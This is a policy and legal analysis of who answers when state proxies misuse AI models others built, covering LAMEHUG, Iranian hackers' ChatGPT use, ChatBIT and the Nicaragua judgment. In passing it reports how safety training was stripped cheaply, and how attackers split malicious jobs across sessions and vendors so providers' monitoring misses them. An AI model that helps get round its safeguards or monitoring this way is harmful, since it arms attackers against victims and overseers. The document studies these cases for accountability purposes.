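# Holding sponsors accountable when proxies use AI systems they did not build

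## What it means to answer for a proxy's use of AI

A proxy is a group outside a state's own organs that serves that state's interests with its support. Militias, hacking crews and private military companies have all acted as proxies. States have long given such groups money, weapons and training, partly because working through them lets a government deny involvement in what they do. Artificial intelligence is a newer form of support. A group that could never train a capable model can still use one that somebody else built, and if it does harm that way, its victims will want to know who else has to answer for it. Answering for it can mean that a court orders a state to pay, a prosecutor charges a company director, a government refuses an export licence, or the victim retaliates.

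An invented example helps to distinguish these. State A supports a militia hostile to its neighbour, State B. State A's intelligence service downloads an AI model that a company has published for anyone to use, trains it further on the control software of power stations and gives it to the militia. It also rents servers from a cloud company, through a front firm, for the militia to run the model on. The militia uses the model to find weaknesses in State B's power grid and break in, leaving a city without electricity for two days. State A denies any involvement.

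A supplier is any state or firm whose model, weights, computing power or weapon ends up in another party's hands, whatever it knew or intended. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run and alter the model without its maker.) The company that published the model and the cloud company are both suppliers, though neither had heard of the militia. State A is both a supplier and a sponsor, because it supports the proxy on purpose.

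In a real case close to this, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, directed a Moscow group, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, to produce disinformation about the 2024 American election with generative AI, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*. The GRU helped pay for the group's AI server and the rent of the apartment that housed it. The group had built its own server because foreign hosting services would have blocked it. The GRU was plainly a sponsor, and the maker of the AI tools, whom the Treasury did not name, was a supplier.

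### What a supplier still sees and can switch off

As the Moscow group's worry about hosting services suggests, the first thing that matters about any supply of AI is how much control the supplier keeps afterwards. It keeps the most when it offers the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the supplier's machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that such a supplier can monitor use, limit it, spot odd activity, cut a customer off, update the safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. The paper argues for restricting who may obtain the strongest models, but this part of its case is common ground, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) has much the same list. The weak point is identifying the customer, since a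 supplier can read every request from a front firm and still not know that a militia is sending them.

A supplier that rents out compute (access to its chips) sees less. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies can already tell, largely from non-confidential information, how much computing a customer has used and for what type of job, such as large-scale training or everyday use of a finished model. In the example, the cloud company could therefore know that someone was running a model on its machines, but not that the model was about power stations. It would have to look inside the customer's work to learn that, which raises the problem of confidentiality, though it can still end the rental.

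Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to fit it for a particular task. A supplier that does this to order has probably seen the examples, so it knows more about the customer's purpose than a company that only rents out servers, and will find it harder to claim ignorance. Whether the supplier can later cut off access depends on whose machines the tuned model runs on. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the supplier's machines. Researchers have used such a service to strip the protections from a closed model, but Toh and Jain point out that the supplier can detect this and revoke access.

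Once the supplier hands over the weights privately, it loses all of those controls over that copy. It still knows who received the weights, and it may have a contract with them. But the recipient can run and modify the model without the supplier's help, and modifying it can be cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. State A is in the supplier's position. It can stop paying for the servers, but the militia can move the weights to other machines.

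A company that publishes its weights openly does not know who has them. Hosting sites can take the model down, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy still has it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes gated access, an option between private and public release in which only approved users, such as researchers, may download the model. Proxies lose little by using open models, since the best of them trail the leading closed ones by roughly six months to a year.

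### Finding, naming and proving the sponsor

Open publication also gives State A an excuse, because it can say the militia downloaded the model like everyone else. Chatham House, the London research institute, makes a related point in a 2026 study of Russia's cyber proxies. It argues that the legal rules on when a state answers for a group date from a time when proxies fought with guns and tanks, which for the most part only states could provide, whereas today a group can buy hacking tools off the shelf. In the example, the evidence of State A's involvement is the custom training and the server bills, since possession of the model proves almost nothing.

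Chatham House separates three senses of attribution, and a victim can succeed at one and get nowhere with the others.

Technical attribution is working out who carried out an attack from evidence such as the malware, the network addresses and the attackers' habits. It can go badly wrong. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts how in 1998 the US Defense Department at first blamed Iraq for break-ins to its networks that came by way of Abu Dhabi, and sent a strike team there. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Attackers also plant false trails. American authorities concluded that the GRU used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. AI makes attribution harder because the attacker, the maker of the model and the sponsor may be three different parties.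 Tests of model provenance, which try to identify the earlier model a given model derives from, would lead State B to the company that published the original, and State B would still have to trace the attack from there to State A.

Political attribution is a government's public statement of who carried out an attack. The statement may rest on good evidence, but making it is a policy decision. In 2024, Germany's foreign ministry publicly linked a hacking campaign against German air traffic control to a group with ties to Russia. In consultations for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, Siebens and Pytlak (2025, *Beyond Denial*) heard that governments in Southeast Asia may prefer to raise such matters quietly. Some victims know who attacked them but say nothing because another interest matters more to them.

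Legal attribution means treating the act, in law, as the act of a state. State B might know for certain that State A gave the militia its model and still be unable to attribute the act to State A, since the law requires a particular kind of link between State A and the militia. Governments seldom attempt legal attribution. Chatham House counts many public accusations over cyber operations, but none in which the accusing state explicitly tied the operation to a breach of international law.

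### Five routes to accountability

The general law on when states answer for wrongs is in the Articles on State Responsibility, adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists. Under the Articles, the conduct must be attributable to the state and must breach one of its international obligations. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* stresses that responsibility requires a breach but not damage. So a blackout in a city does not by itself give State B a legal claim. State B would have to identify the rule that was broken, which might be the ban on intervening in another state's affairs or, if the two are at war, the rules that protect civilians. It might also claim a violation of its sovereignty, though governments disagree about what sovereignty prohibits in cyberspace.

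On the first route, State B argues that the militia's act counts as State A's own. It does if the militia acted on State A's instructions or under its direction or control. International courts have applied two tests of control: the stricter requires effective control of the specific operation, and the looser requires overall control of the group. Providing money and equipment alone does not meet either test.

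The second route holds State A to account for its own conduct, not the militia's. One version is complicity, which means knowingly helping another to commit a wrong. Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* sets out the conditions in Article 16 of the Articles: the helper knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful, intends its help to facilitate the act, does in fact facilitate it, and would itself be in the wrong if it did the same thing. But Article 16 is about helping another *state*, so State B needs a rule that covers help to armed groups. In wartime the Geneva Conventions provide one, since they oblige states not to encourage private groups to break the laws of war. The Arms Trade Treaty also forbids states to authorise transfers of weapons or their parts when they know the items would be used for war crimes, and Boutin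 thinks this arguably covers AI for use in weapons systems.

The other version is due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that a state knows or should know about. If the rented servers are in State A, State B can argue that State A allowed its territory to be used for the attack, without having to prove who gave the militia its orders. The strength of this argument depends partly on whether State A accepts the duty. Most governments that have published a view treat it as binding in cyberspace, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

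Courts can also hold the firms and the people who run them liable. International criminal law applies to individuals, so a prosecutor need not show that the militia's act was State A's. Chatham House suggests that the heads of Russian hosting companies could be liable for war crimes if they provide essential services for attacks on Ukraine. The test is demanding, because the contribution must be substantial and made for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A cloud company that took State A's front firm for an ordinary customer would fall far short of it. A civil suit for damages is another possibility. Liability is less clear for the company that published the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open model to do harm.

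Licensing works earlier than any of these. A government can forbid a firm to export a model, chips or a service without permission, and base its decision on end use, meaning what the recipient will do with the item. It doesn't have to prove a wrong, because none has happened yet. Licensing is hard to apply to weights on a public website, because there is no particular recipient to assess. Governments can also suspend exports after a wrong has happened, to press a state to stop. Zigane finds them reluctant to do so with AI weapons, and attributes this to alliances and the money in the arms trade.

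Last, the victim can act for itself. It may impose sanctions, which require far less proof than a court would. The American order behind the Treasury's measures against the Moscow group covers anyone who has "sponsored, concealed, or otherwise been complicit in" election interference, and the Treasury did not have to allege a breach of international law. If State B can show that State A broke international law, it may also take countermeasures, which are steps that would be unlawful if State A had not broken the law first, such as freezing State A's assets. Countermeasures may not involve force. State B may use force only if the blackout amounts to an armed attack, and even then lawyers dispute whether it may strike a militia whose act is not attributable to a state.

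### When the prospect of a response deters

State A will weigh all of this before it hands anything over. Siebens and Pytlak describe what deterrence requires: would-be offenders have to expect that someone will catch and punish them, and that the punishment will outweigh the benefit. Written as a condition on the sponsor:

chance of being identified × chance of a response × cost of that response > sponsor's gain

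Suppose, using invented numbers, that the blackout is worth 12 units to State A and a serious response would do it 50 units of harm. State B has a 30 per cent chance of identifying State A as the sponsor and, if it does, a 20 per cent chance of responding. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.2 × 50 = 3, which is less than 12, so State A goes ahead.

| What State B changes | Chance of identification | Chance of response | Expected penalty | Exceeds the gain of 12? |
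|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | No |
| Much better forensics | 0.9 | 0.2 | 9 | No |
| Perfect forensics | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 | No |
| Only its readiness to respond | 0.3 | 0.9 | 13.5 | Yes |

Better identification cannot raise the sponsor's expected penalty above the chance of a response times the harm it would do to the sponsor, a product of 10 here. If the sponsor stands to gain more than that, no test of where a model came from will deter it.

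If the numbers were different and State B always hit back once it was sure, forensics would be nearly all that mattered. The actual practice that Siebens and Pytlak describe looks more like the invented case. The United States has sanctioned hundreds of people and organisations over cyber activity since 2015, yet the countries that governments have publicly named do not seem to have curtailed their operations much, and policymakers are often unwilling to accept the consequences of a response that would hurt. Siebens and Pytlak allow that deterrence may work against the most severe attacks, since there have been few of them.

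The formula also wrongly treats its terms as independent. Governments hold back from legal claims partly because they lack evidence they could confidently defend, so better evidence should raise the chance of a response as well as the chance of identification. This is a fair argument for investing in forensics, and it would mean the second and third lines of the table are too pessimistic.

But better attribution can also weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model in which one defender faces several possible attackers, sees only an unreliable signal of who attacked, and wants to punish only the guilty. Some improvements in attribution help, such as fewer false alarms. Others make deterrence worse, including pursuing too much certainty. Roughly, a defender who used to retaliate on fairly good evidence now has a sharper test and holds back when the result is inconclusive,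 which attackers can foresee.

In the same model, when one attacker grows more aggressive, it also draws suspicion away from the rest, who then have less to fear and attack more. State A could exploit this by giving the militia an AI model made in a third country that State B already distrusts. Baliga and colleagues find that the defender does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, though the best policy may be to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. For State B, that would mean deciding before an attack what proof of sponsorship it will act on, and announcing that standard.

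## LAMEHUG: Russian hackers, a Chinese model and a public host

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported on malware whose operators used a model that a Chinese company had released publicly. They accessed it through an American company's public service. Unlike the militia in the blackout example, they did not need a sponsor to supply the model.

According to The Hacker News (2025), CERT-UA first received reports on 10 July of emails to Ukrainian government bodies that seemed to come from ministry officials. The hackers had sent them from an email account they had broken into. The emails had a compressed file attached, which contained a program disguised as a document. CERT-UA named the program LAMEHUG.

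SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the Ukrainian state agency to which CERT-UA belongs, describes what LAMEHUG did on a victim's computer. It collected basic facts about the machine, such as its hardware and network connections, then searched the usual folders for Office documents and sent them to the attackers. Spying programs have done this for decades, usually with their commands written into them, but LAMEHUG contained plain-language descriptions of its tasks. It sent these to a large language model over the internet and ran the commands that came back.

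The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba Cloud. LAMEHUG called it through Hugging Face, as Security Affairs' *LameHug* notes. Hugging Face is an American company that hosts published models and lets customers use many of them through an API, without downloading anything.

Using a public service suited the attackers because a model of that size is too big to send as an email attachment. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques, classes LAMEHUG's requests as communication through legitimate web services, which lets an attacker's traffic pass for ordinary use. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* quotes IBM's security researchers, who thought the method could let attackers change tactics during a break-in without sending new malware, and could make detection harder.

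Still, the model added little. According to MITRE, it returned one-line Windows commands. Any competent programmer could have written these, so the hackers could have put them in the program themselves if Alibaba had never published the model.

### What Alibaba and Hugging Face could have known

CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that SSSCIP describes as controlled by Russian special services. Outside researchers connect the group with the GRU, the military intelligence agency that paid for the Moscow disinformation group's server. According to the British law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the case, *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), CERT-UA gave no reasons for linking the attack to APT28, so outsiders have to take it on trust.

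If the link is right, the spying counts as Russia's own conduct under international law, because the GRU is an organ of the Russian state. Ukraine would not have to prove that anyone in Moscow ordered or controlled the operation, as it would with a militia. It would still have to name a rule that the spying broke, which is difficult because international law has no general ban on espionage.

Alibaba trained the model and released it in November 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. Alibaba must have known, as any toolmaker would, that some users would be criminals or spies, but it had no way to know that APT28 was among them. LAMEHUG sent its requests to Hugging Face, which could process them without Alibaba seeing them.

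Hugging Face was better placed, because the requests passed through its service. Such requests normally carry an access key that belongs to an account, so it could in principle have found which accounts the hackers were using. But a request for a command to list a computer's hardware or copy some documents looks like it came from a system administrator. The sign of an attack would have been the same few requests arriving from machines in Ukrainian ministries. To notice that, Hugging Face would have had to examine its customers' requests routinely, which raises the same confidentiality objection as it does for cloud companies.

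Hugging Face's position changed once CERT-UA published its findings. From then on, the company could have known that a hostile state was using its service for a particular purpose, and it could still block the keys. A supplier that was blameless before such a disclosure can have a lot to explain afterwards, even if it has supplied nothing new.

On these facts, neither company comes close to complicity, because neither knew of the attack or wanted to help it. The Chinese government is even further from complicity, since SSSCIP alleged no Chinese part in the operation and the nationality of the model's maker gives Ukraine no claim against China. Tests of the model's ancestry would not have helped, because LAMEHUG's requests already specified the model, which led investigators to a company that had not sponsored the hackers.

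### When the maker runs the model

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, also runs the service and keeps records of what users ask. Its dealings with two hacking groups tied to Iran show how much a developer can learn by doing so.

OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) describes a group that public reporting links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of the country's armed forces. The group attacks the industrial controllers that run water plants and factories. In November 2023 it broke into equipment at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the next month a similar attack cut off water in part of County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. OpenAI closed accounts that appeared to belong to the group, whose users had asked about industrial equipment in Jordan, default passwords, faults in common software and errors in their own scripts.

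OpenAI could also use these questions to identify technologies that the group had not been known to target, which gives the people who run them a useful warning. Alibaba could not have offered Ukraine anything comparable. But OpenAI did not link the users to an Iranian group from its records alone. It relied on what it called "an assessment from a credible source".

OpenAI concluded that its models gave the group only limited help, of a kind available without AI. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders cannot inspect the conversations. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), by the security company Recorded Future, draws on other evidence and similarly finds that AI sped up what Iranian hackers were already doing but did not give them new abilities. The speed may still matter. CloudSEK, another firm cited in the report, estimated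 that an attacker with AI could list reachable American industrial devices with known default passwords in under five minutes.

The second group, Ababil of Minab, appeared during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. It took its name from the Iranian city where more than 175 teachers and children died at a school, according to The Record's *Iranian intelligence service behind hack of LA transit system, researchers say*. It presented itself as a band of volunteers. In March it broke into the Los Angeles transit authority. Trains and buses kept running, but the authority had to check hundreds of servers before bringing them back online. On 11 April it attacked Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service, with a script that deleted customers' data on 58 database servers.

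The Israeli firm Gambit Security found, without needing OpenAI's records, that the group had used ChatGPT to correct this script. *The LA Metro Attack Wasn't Hacktivism* (Paganini, 2026) explains that a video the attackers published accidentally showed a browser tab with a ChatGPT conversation. In it, the operator asked how to leave the system's own databases out of the deletion, and the code that ChatGPT recommended matched what the script later did.

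Gambit linked the attackers to Iran through evidence unrelated to AI. It found that someone had moved files onto their server from an internet address previously connected to a fake trauma-support website for Israeli soldiers. Israel's cyber directorate had blamed that site on a known Iranian group, and other researchers had tied the same infrastructure to Black Shadow, a group working for Iran's intelligence ministry. Gambit has high confidence in the connection. The security firm Hunt.io repeated Gambit's finding in *Ababil of Minab Exposed* but had not verified it independently.

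Even if Gambit is right, Ababil of Minab may or may not be a proxy. The name could belong to employees of the intelligence ministry, in which case the group is a state organ like APT28, operating under a cover name. It could also belong to contractors, and Iran would then answer for their acts only if it had instructed or controlled them. A group that works "on behalf of" a ministry might be either. Similarly, CyberAv3ngers' "affiliation" with the IRGC could mean membership or support. OpenAI cannot settle this, because users' conversations are unlikely to reveal their employment status.

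Closing accounts also has limits. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI banned more accounts in October 2026, two years after its bans on CyberAv3ngers. OpenAI had pieced together how a Russian operation ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently believed the work was genuine. But SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* describes criminals who split a malicious job into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions or several companies' models, so that no company sees the whole job.

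Attackers can also switch to other models. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told Cybersecurity Dive that Iranian hackers may turn to Chinese models. If they ran open-weight Chinese models on their own computers, no company would have a record of what they asked.

### A licence that Meta could not enforce

In an earlier case, a maker published a model and tried to keep some control through the licence. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They wanted it to help gather intelligence and make operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation.

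By then Meta could do little else. The researchers had their own copy of the weights, and their use of the model became public because they had written a paper about it. Meta could in theory have sued for breach of the licence, but even a win would not have removed the weights from a Chinese military institute.

The clause was still useful because complicity depends largely on what the helper knew and intended, and a published ban on military use is evidence that Meta did not intend this use. A firm could abuse such a clause by including it with every copy and ignoring users who break it, so a court should ask what the firm did when it learned of a breach. Meta could do little, but the question matters more when the maker still runs the model, as OpenAI does, because it can then end the breach.

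### Groups that use open models now

Criminals have used open models for some years. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) notes that WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and fraudulent emails, was built on GPT-J, an early open model. SentinelOne sees growing interest among criminals in running models themselves, partly because doing so sends less usage data to others.

Open-weight models have improved in 2026 and are approaching the hacking ability of the leading American companies' models, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). The article also describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which one hacker used AI agents to automate most of the work, including negotiating with the victim. A writer for Lawfare examined another attack, in which a hacker with limited skill used closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safeguards did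 very little to prevent it. The writer judged that a Qwen model running on the hacker's own machine could now do the same work.

The best documented cases of 2026 involve Chinese groups. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, reported in August that hackers had turned to the open-weight models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, because they are capable, cheap and easy to customise. According to CybersecAsia, TeamT5 found that a group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws, and that another, Teleboyi, used it to collect about 1,000 internet addresses and map companies' networks. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a model that the researchers believe was DeepSeek's.

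They believed it but could not confirm it because, according to OODA Loop's summary, the model could not always be identified. TeamT5 also calls the groups state-affiliated, so they are not clear examples of non-state hackers, and "affiliated" leaves the same doubt as with the Iranian groups.

TeamT5 says the groups chose DeepSeek for its price and performance, which would appeal equally to a thief in Brazil. The choice therefore doesn't by itself point to a sponsor, even though the hackers and the model are Chinese and the target is in Taiwan. A hacker who downloads DeepSeek's weights has the same relationship to DeepSeek as APT28 had to Alibaba. DeepSeek also sells access to models on its own servers, and if the groups used that service, the company would be in OpenAI's position, with records to search and accounts to close. DeepSeek's responsibility depends more on whether the groups used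 its weights or its service than on where it is based.

### Does giving a model away excuse the maker?

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the decisions it made. The model's maker controls training, testing and release. A site such as Hugging Face controls what checks it runs on the models it hosts and who may download them. Whoever builds a product on the model decides what data and tools it can reach, and users answer for deliberate misuse. One company holds most of these powers over a closed model, but open release divides them among unconnected parties, so several may share responsibility for one incident.

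He uses Drupal as an example. If somebody runs a fraudulent website on it, the fraudster is responsible, not Drupal's developers. The developers are responsible for how they handle security flaws in their own code, because they decide when to release a fix and when to tell the public.

Under this principle, APT28 bears nearly all the responsibility for LAMEHUG. Alibaba would be accountable for its testing and its decision to publish the model. But careful testing would probably have changed little, because a programming model that could not produce ordinary Windows commands would be of little use to honest users.

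Bryan Choi, an American law professor, worries instead that people assume the label "open source" brings immunity from lawsuits. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) traces the idea to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from claims by people they injured and that courts have since discredited. Neither a donor's generosity nor the benefit to the public cancels the duty to take reasonable care.

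An earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), makes the case by analogy with gifts of food and blood. Under the common law, giving contaminated food away instead of selling it made no difference to liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection, and Choi would let lawmakers do the same for code. The analogy is weaker for malicious use. Contaminated food harms people who eat it in the normal way, whereas LAMEHUG's victims were harmed because a third party chose to turn a working product against them. Courts are generally slower to hold a supplier liable when someone else's deliberate crime comes between the product and the harm.

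Buytaert's and Choi's positions overlap. Buytaert does not exempt makers, and Choi's standard of reasonable care would probably clear Alibaba too. They differ over what it means to give up control. Once the weights are public, the maker can say that it had no power to prevent what followed. On Choi's reasoning, that is no defence if a careful maker would have seen the danger and not published. Buytaert can agree, since the maker controls the decision to release, but anyone who looks only at who had control on the day of the attack will excuse the maker.

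Current American law tends to do that. Nobel and colleagues note that a maker can point to the licence, which disclaims liability, and to negligence law, which generally does not compensate purely financial loss. A maker that has given up control can also argue that it did not legally cause the harm. They conclude that publishing the components of a dangerous system, which cannot be undone, may carry the least legal risk. Meanwhile, a company that documents its safety tests and keeps logs creates evidence for the people who sue it. OpenAI's detailed account of what CyberAv3ngers asked is that sort of record, and Alibaba has nothing similar to disclose.

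This is a bad incentive, and it strengthens the case for judging makers by the care they took before release. At that stage a maker can test what the model will do for an attacker, leave dangerous material out of the training data, publish a weaker version, give the weights only to approved users or keep them private. After release it can issue a better version, ask hosting sites to remove the old one, publish a warning and help investigators, but none of these steps affects the copies people have already downloaded.

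MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to the apparent exemption of open models from the American government's safety reviews. Some people say that safety duties on these models are pointless because anyone with a copy can strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, which is true, but as Toh and Jain note, the supplier of a closed model can catch it happening. MacCarthy's stronger argument is that most people get open models from a few hosting sites and cloud companies, which governments can regulate.

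Buytaert thinks a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that a ban would reduce the danger rather than send people to another country's download site. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, though he thought one would eventually appear. Choi's rule would apply to much less serious harm, because a court can award damages for an ordinary injury without forbidding anyone to publish. Nobel and colleagues warn that small teams cannot afford lawsuits, so a badly designed rule would leave open models to big companies. The First Amendment might also limit what US law can do about publishing weights.

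They suggest that hosts could be held liable where misuse was foreseeable and the host could have prevented it. In the LAMEHUG case, this liability would have applied to Hugging Face only after CERT-UA published its findings, when the company could have blocked the hackers' keys. APT28 could then have run the same model on its own server. The group would have lost the cover of a well-known website, and Ukraine could have blocked the server's address without cutting off anyone else.

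## The contras: what a state answers for when it arms a force

In the 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels who fought the government of Nicaragua. Unlike Alibaba, which published its model without knowing that Russian hackers would use it, the United States chose the group it supplied, knew what that group wanted and eventually admitted its support in public. Lawyers still start from the case of the contras when they ask how far a state is responsible for a group it has armed.

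Nicaragua brought the case in April 1984 to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. In its 1986 judgment, *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the court held that the United States had broken international law by supporting the contras. But it held that the killings and kidnappings Nicaragua blamed on the contras were not acts of the United States.

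### What the United States supplied

The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, came to power in July 1979 after the fall of the dictator Anastasio Somoza. The United States at first gave the new government economic aid, but ended it in 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. In March of that year President Reagan authorised the CIA to act covertly against the Sandinistas.

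Before American money arrived, the armed opposition was small. A Nicaraguan vice-minister told the International Court of Justice (1986) that it consisted of a few badly armed bands, which mostly stole cattle and killed some civilians near the border. Once the money arrived, the force grew from 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983, according to press accounts.

Edgar Chamorro, a former leader of the main contra group, the FDN, described the CIA's help in a sworn statement. The agency paid salaries and delivered assault rifles, mortars, ammunition, uniforms and radios. Argentine officers on its payroll trained the fighters in sabotage and demolition until CIA staff took over. The agency also passed on the movements of Nicaraguan troops, which it tracked with intercepted calls, broken codes and satellites. Chamorro said the CIA also told the contras in 1983 to leave farms and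 crops alone, then gave the opposite order in 1984.

The Court found that the United States had "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized" the FDN, and that the contras had planned a number of operations with American advisers or in close collaboration with them. Nicaragua's lawyers pointed out that every contra offensive had followed a new round of funding, but the Court did not accept this as proof that the United States had planned each one. The contras kept fighting after Congress cut off military aid in October 1984.

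### Why the contras' abuses were not American acts

Nicaragua could have won on this point by showing that the contras were in effect part of the US government. That required complete dependence, and the contras did not seem completely dependent because they kept going after US military aid ended. A committee of the US House of Representatives had concluded in 1983 that the United States could control the contras only by ending its support. The Court agreed that this gave the United States potential control, but it saw no clear evidence that the United States had used that control widely enough for the contras to count as acting on its behalf.

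The alternative was to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The Court held that even a decisive American part in paying for the contras, training them, selecting their targets and planning their operations would not be enough in itself, because contras could still have murdered or kidnapped people without American control. The judges did not decide whether the abuses had happened, since on this reasoning the United States would not have been responsible for them anyway.

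In the same judgment, the International Court of Justice did attribute some operations to the United States. In early 1984, mines damaged ships in Nicaraguan ports. According to the Court's own summary, the people who laid them were paid and instructed by an American government agency and supervised by its agents. The Court treated the mining as an American act. It did the same with attacks on oil installations and a naval base because American agents had helped to plan, direct and support them, although nobody had proved that US military personnel took a direct part. Responsibility depended on whether the United States ran the particular operation, whoever carried it out.

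### What the United States did answer for

After declining to attribute the contras' conduct to the United States, the Court considered what the United States had itself done. It held, by twelve votes to three on each breach, that arming and training the contras involved the threat or use of force against Nicaragua, and that all the support, including money, intelligence and logistics, was an unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs. Supplying money did not itself involve the threat or use of force. The Court did not need to decide whether the United States wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas, because the United States meant to coerce Nicaragua over matters a state may decide for itself and backed armed bands that aimed to overthrow the government.

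The CIA had also written a manual on psychological operations for the contras, which advised them to "neutralize" carefully selected targets such as judges and police officials. According to Chamorro, about 2,000 copies were distributed. The Court held that by distributing the manual, the United States had breached its duty not to encourage violations of the laws of war, but it did not attribute any resulting killings to the United States. A state can therefore be responsible for supplying instructions for a crime without being responsible for the crime itself, a distinction that is also relevant when an AI model writes the instructions.

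The United States argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels were getting weapons through Nicaragua. The judges rejected the defence, partly because only an armed attack permits force in self-defence, and supplying arms to rebels is not an armed attack. They added that any countermeasures against Nicaragua were for El Salvador and its neighbours to take, not a third state, and certainly not by force. The ruling therefore protects sponsors as well as restraining them. If State A, the sponsor in the invented blackout example, only arms the militia, State B may not bomb State A for it.

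### When a group's conduct becomes the state's

In December 2001 the UN General Assembly annexed the Articles on State Responsibility to a resolution (United Nations, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). Courts use the articles as a statement of existing law, although they are not a treaty. Four of them matter most for proxies.

Article 4 covers the state's own organs, such as ministries, armies, courts and police forces. A state can't avoid responsibility by leaving a body off its official list of organs if the body in fact works as one. Russia is responsible for what GRU officers do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their orders. Chatham House notes that a hacking firm under contract to a state might also count as an organ, depending on the terms of the contract, though this could be hard to prove.

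Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but are empowered by national law to exercise some governmental authority, such as a private company with police powers. A state trying to hide its involvement is unlikely to grant such authority by law. Chatham House reports an argument that Article 5 could reach the Russian agencies that tried to influence the 2016 American election, because their work was so widespread and systematic, but it considers the article's test hard to meet.

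Most proxy cases depend on Article 8, which makes a state responsible for conduct that people carry out on its instructions or under its direction or control. The article does not define control, so the courts' disagreement over it matters. Iran's responsibility for Ababil of Minab would depend on this article if the group consists of contractors.

Under Article 11, a state answers for conduct that others began if it later acknowledges that conduct and adopts it as its own. The usual example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Students occupied the embassy, and the occupation became an act of Iran when the country's leaders approved it and chose to prolong it. Praise alone is not enough. In 2017 President Putin spoke of the theoretical possibility that patriotic hackers had interfered in the American election. Chatham House thinks Article 11 would have applied only if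 he had unequivocally endorsed their acts as part of a Russian state effort. The blackout would become State A's act if State A announced that its fighters had caused it and would keep the power off, though it is unlikely to do so.

### Overall control, and the Court's reply

In 1999 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, faced some charges that applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was in effect fighting for the government in Belgrade. The judges thought effective control was too strict a test for an organised armed group, because a state can control such a group through its chain of command without issuing instructions for each operation. They required overall control, meaning that the state pays for and equips the group and also helps to organise,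 coordinate or plan its military activity. For individuals and loosely organised groups they kept a stricter rule, under which the state must have given specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards.

In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention, the International Court of Justice rejected the overall control test for state responsibility. It said that the Yugoslavia tribunal tried individuals and had no need to settle when states are responsible. The court allowed that the test might be the right way to decide whether a war is international. But it held that a state answers only for its own conduct, and that the test stretched the link between the state and the group too far.

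In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men after capturing the town of Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice held that this was genocide. Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable money and military support and had paid some of their officers' salaries. But to attribute the killings to Serbia, the Court required that Belgrade had given instructions or exercised effective control in each operation in which violations occurred. It concluded that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided to kill the men without instructions from Belgrade, and that Serbia had therefore not committed the genocide.

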